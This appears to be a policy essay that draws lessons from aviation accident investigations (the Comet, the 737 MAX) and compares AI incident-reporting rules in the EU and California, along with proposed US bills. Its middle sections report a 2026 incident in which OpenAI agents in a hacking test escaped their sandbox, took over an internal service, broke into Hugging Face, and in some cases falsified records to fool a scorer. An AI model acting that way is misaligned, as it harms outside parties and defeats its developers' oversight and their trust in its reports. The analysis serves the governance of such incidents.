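The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, began flying for the British airline BOAC in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets while a committee considered several possible causes, including wing fatigue, and concluded that fire was the most likely. Engineers modified the aircraft accordingly, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

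Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water. They raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights and loaded the wings with jacks. Water compresses very little, so a burst cabin would release little energy and leave the evidence intact. The aircraft had already made 1,221 pressurised flights, and the cabin split after another 1,836 simulated flights, for a total of 3,057. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

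The tank test showed that fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, could destroy a Comet cabin long before the aircraft wore out. The test alone could not establish that fatigue had destroyed the cabin at Elba, which had made fewer than half as many flights. Evidence for that came from a piece of the cabin roof that salvage crews recovered from the sea. It had two windows for radio direction-finding aerials, and investigators found signs of a fatigue crack near the corner of one of them.

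De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and one of its test sections had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, roughly 14 times as many as the Elba aircraft. But the result was misleading because engineers had earlier pressurized the same section to twice its normal working pressure to check its strength. This had stretched the metal around the windows and left it in compression when the pressure fell, which slowed the growth of cracks.

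In its 1955 report, the Court of Inquiry under Lord Cohen attributed the Elba accident to structural failure of the pressure cabin, caused by fatigue. It thought the same explanation fitted the Naples crash, but it was less definite because too little of the wreckage was available.

The popular explanation that the Comet failed because it had square windows is only partly right. Stress does concentrate at corners, and de Havilland gave later Comets rounder windows as well as thicker skin. But the original windows already had rounded corners, and the crack found in the Elba wreckage was at an aerial window, not a passenger window. The explanation also leaves out the thin skin, the bolt holes near the window's edge, the underestimated stresses and the misleading test.

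The Comet failures were attributed to fatigue, which can affect any part that is loaded repeatedly, so the changes that followed were broad. A rule based on "square windows" would have covered only one shape of opening. Manufacturers came to test whole airframes through many simulated flights, normally with a separate airframe for the strength tests. They also made more use of fail-safe design, in which the rest of the structure can carry the load after one part breaks. US rules adopted in 1956 let a manufacturer either show that a structure would outlast its service life or make it fail-safe. The Comet was not the only reason for these changes, as engineers were already working on both problems.

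This wording had a gap too. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter crashed at Lusaka after fatigue broke its tailplane, which Boeing had designed to be fail-safe. The backup structure worked only if inspectors found the first crack in time, and they had not. In 1978 the FAA began to require manufacturers to calculate how cracks would grow and to set inspections to catch them. It did not explicitly require full-scale fatigue test evidence until 1998, ten years after many small cracks joined up and tore part of the roof off an Aloha Airlines 737.

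### The 737 MAX reports

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, one sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

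Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in October 2019 and did not rank them. The table pairs each factor with a later change on the same subject, though some of these changes had begun before the report was published.

| Indonesian factor | Later change | Would a finding of "faulty software" have led to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond | Expert review of such assumptions, ordered by Congress | No |
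| An incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, which made one sensor seem acceptable | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA | Probably not |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | New software compares two sensors | Yes |
| Manuals and training left out MCAS | New procedures and simulator training | Only in part |
| An alert for disagreeing sensors did not work | Alert restored | Perhaps |
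| A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor | FAA revoked the shop's certificate | No |
| The sensor's installation test may not have been done properly | Sensor test before each aircraft returned to service | No |
| The previous crew's problems were not fully logged | Recommendation to Lion Air | No |
| The crew could not manage the alerts, MCAS and radio calls together | Training, and new legal limits on older alerting systems | No |

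Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, identified the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands in response to the false sensor reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted to add the crew's handling of the trim and engine thrust. The French accident board, the BEA, similarly objected that the report had not properly analysed the crew's performance, and pointed to checklists they had not applied. Ethiopia attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought the sensor had probably hit a bird.

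Both objections are compatible with Ethiopia's main finding. MCAS and the crew's response may each have been necessary for the crash. But these two causes call for different remedies, and a report that doesn't discuss the crew gives airlines little reason to change their training. The sensor dispute matters less for MCAS itself, because software that compares two sensors protects against both bird strikes and electrical faults. It matters more for the sensor's manufacturer, which would have to inspect other units only if the fault was electrical.

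The rules changed before this argument was settled. In September 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. In November 2020, the FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, on condition that airlines installed new software and moved some wiring. Engineers had found the wiring hazard while reviewing the aircraft, though it had not caused either crash. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf and told it to require safety management systems from manufacturers. The FAA finished the rule requiring those systems in April 2024.

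A finding that blamed only the software would probably have been enough to stop MCAS from causing a third crash. But it would not have given anyone a reason to examine how Boeing and the FAA came to accept the software, so the next system could have relied on the same assumptions about pilots. It is harder to show that the wider reforms worked. The act focused on how the FAA approves designs, whereas the door-plug blowout of January 2024 happened because bolts were left out at the factory.

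### What AI reporting rules ask about cause

AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA's certification process, and most of the new law on AI incidents covers an earlier step, reporting. The rules differ in how much a developer must establish about an incident's cause.

| Rule | What triggers a report | What it must establish about cause | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | A causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
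| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Why the incident qualifies | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The EU AI Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm such as death or serious damage to property. Under Article 73, a provider must report such an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can't investigate indefinitely before reporting, because the article sets deadlines, but it may file an incomplete report and add to it later.

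Because of the word "indirectly", if a doctor follows a model's advice to give methotrexate daily and the patient dies, the doctor's decision does not break the causal link. The provider could not escape the duty to report by calling the death a user error, as Amazon called its outage, because the duty does not depend on which cause was most important. But the act does not attach a number to "reasonable likelihood", whereas the ATSB uses 66%, and the provider makes the first judgment about its own product.

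Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would complicate the usual practice of rolling back first and investigating afterwards, although a provider could comply by giving notice quickly, and could preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the system before changing it.

None of this has much practical effect yet, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

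The code of practice for general-purpose models is already in use. Signing it is voluntary, but it sets out how developers can meet a reporting duty that has applied under the act since August 2025. It requires more detail about causes than the other two rules do. The root cause analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. Developers must also include patterns from their monitoring that may be connected, such as data on near misses. So despite its name, the analysis can cover several causes. But the required items are mostly about the model and its safeguards, so a developer could complete the analysis without explaining why managers had restarted a test. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, which is ample time to trace a faulty prompt but short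 if engineers can confirm the fault only by retraining a model.

California requires the least information in incident reports. Under the reporting section of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, a report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It has no entry for the cause, whereas the recall form at least had one, where Cruise wrote "NR". The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, but other developers are unlikely to learn from it how to avoid the same failure.

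### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to California. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark identifies which part of the law's definition the breach failed to meet. The definition has four alternatives, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full.

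| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No known theft of weights or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
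| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three alternatives depend on harm, so the officials' answer is easy to understand for those, but the fourth is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law covers only incidents that injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That summary omits the fourth alternative, which is the only one the exclusion applies to. The exclusion also covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking.

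Some agents falsified records, but apparently to fool a scorer they imagined rather than OpenAI's staff. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. The conclusion is therefore defensible, but another official could have reached the opposite one without misreading the law.

The three harm-based alternatives have a bigger weakness, which is that whether a loss of control injures anyone depends partly on what the agents happen to break into. The same agents with the same persistence could have reached a hospital's network instead of a company that hosts datasets, and a rule triggered by injury would treat the two break-ins as different kinds of event. The Therac-20's blown fuses had the same cause as two deaths on the Therac-25, but an injury rule would have required a report only on the deaths.

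State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That claim is untested. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but audits might not catch a message board that appears between visits. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but, since the breach, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened. New York's RAISE Act copied California's definition, so it has the same gap.

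SB 53 has another reporting requirement that might have revealed the danger. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But those summaries cover risks that a developer has assessed, and OpenAI's incident response leaders had not known about the message board. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

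### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation, proposed changes to both the state and the EU rules in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief argues that the breach exposed gaps on both sides of the Atlantic. California did not require a report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Kara made seven recommendations:

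1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to that agent.
5. Specify the data that developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
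7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation is the easiest to defend, because the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents all began in tests. The fourth addresses a problem from July, when for days Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was.

Near misses are harder to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. An agent that tries a forbidden command and is blocked might qualify, and a large developer could see thousands of such cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that high volumes of alerts already burden the people who check them, and list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. Too many trivial reports could also cause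 reviewers to miss an important one. A narrower rule, such as requiring a report whenever a model gains access to a system without its developer's authorisation, would avoid most of this. It would have covered OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service, though California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen after the attack.

The main argument for independent investigation is that the voluntary one left out subjects such as training and OpenAI's own response. An investigator with legal powers could have set the scope and would not have needed an invitation to return. Developers can object that investigators would see trade secrets and details useful to attackers. The NTSB faces some of the same difficulty under its party system, but the weights of a model that can break into companies are more dangerous to leak than an aircraft maker's drawings.

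Preserving data raises a privacy concern, because the logs may contain users' conversations. The concern is strong for deployed chatbots and much weaker for tests like ExploitGym, in which nearly all the text comes from agents. A preservation rule also has to cover the period from the first warning signs onward, which the transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry did not.

People who agree on the goals of incident reporting disagree about safe harbours. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argued that developers withhold information that could increase their legal exposure, so the law should protect what they disclose. The obvious objection is that a company could avoid paying the people it harmed by reporting promptly. That risk depends largely on what the law protects. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits but leaves the underlying facts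 available to both sides. Similar protection for AI incident reports would remove one reason for developers to stay silent, without excusing their conduct. It should not extend to a company that conceals part of the event, as Cruise did when it withheld the fact that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

The published evidence does not show how much each proposal would reduce repeat incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* draws on nine safety-critical industries, which can suggest designs that work, but whether those designs would suit AI is still unknown. Research on hospitals finds that they still mostly produce weak remedies after decades of reporting and analysing incidents, so the seventh recommendation may be the most important.

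### Bills for an investigation board

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed two federal boards to investigate incidents involving AI. Senator Edward Markey's bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, would create an independent, five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

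The other bill is the ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November by Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would create a board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to identify the root causes of major incidents. The board would have no enforcement powers and could not assign liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that members would need a majority vote to open an investigation.

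Both bills follow the NTSB in separating investigation from punishment. Markey's board would be more independent, which matters because the government can be one of the causes, as the FAA was at Washington. In January 2025, the department that houses CISA dismissed all the members of an earlier panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Both bills also define the boards' work in terms of cyber incidents, so a model that gives fatal medical advice would probably fall outside their remit, even if every hospital in the country used it.

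Two other bills would require reports without creating a board. The difference in their wording is instructive.

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to shut down. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that it would also require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records.
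- Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, announced in June in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour to the Department of Commerce. Attempts to evade human oversight would count, whether or not they had caused harm.

Lieu and Moran introduced the first bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, and the breach began in a structured test. The exclusion makes sense when a model misbehaves inside a sealed test, because such tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, but not once the model gets out. The drafters could keep the exclusion and add an exception for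 any test that affects somebody else's systems.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers as it was introduced. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at the start of December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

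Insurers could act without waiting for Congress. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers pool incident data and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and its product tests became widely used standards. Trout and colleagues also cite a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and helped sharply reduce deaths. Several of them work for insurers, including one that specialises in AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea. Insurers also mainly investigate losses they might have to pay for, so they would have much more reason to find out why a customer's agent ordered the wrong laptops than to study an escape that cost nobody anything.
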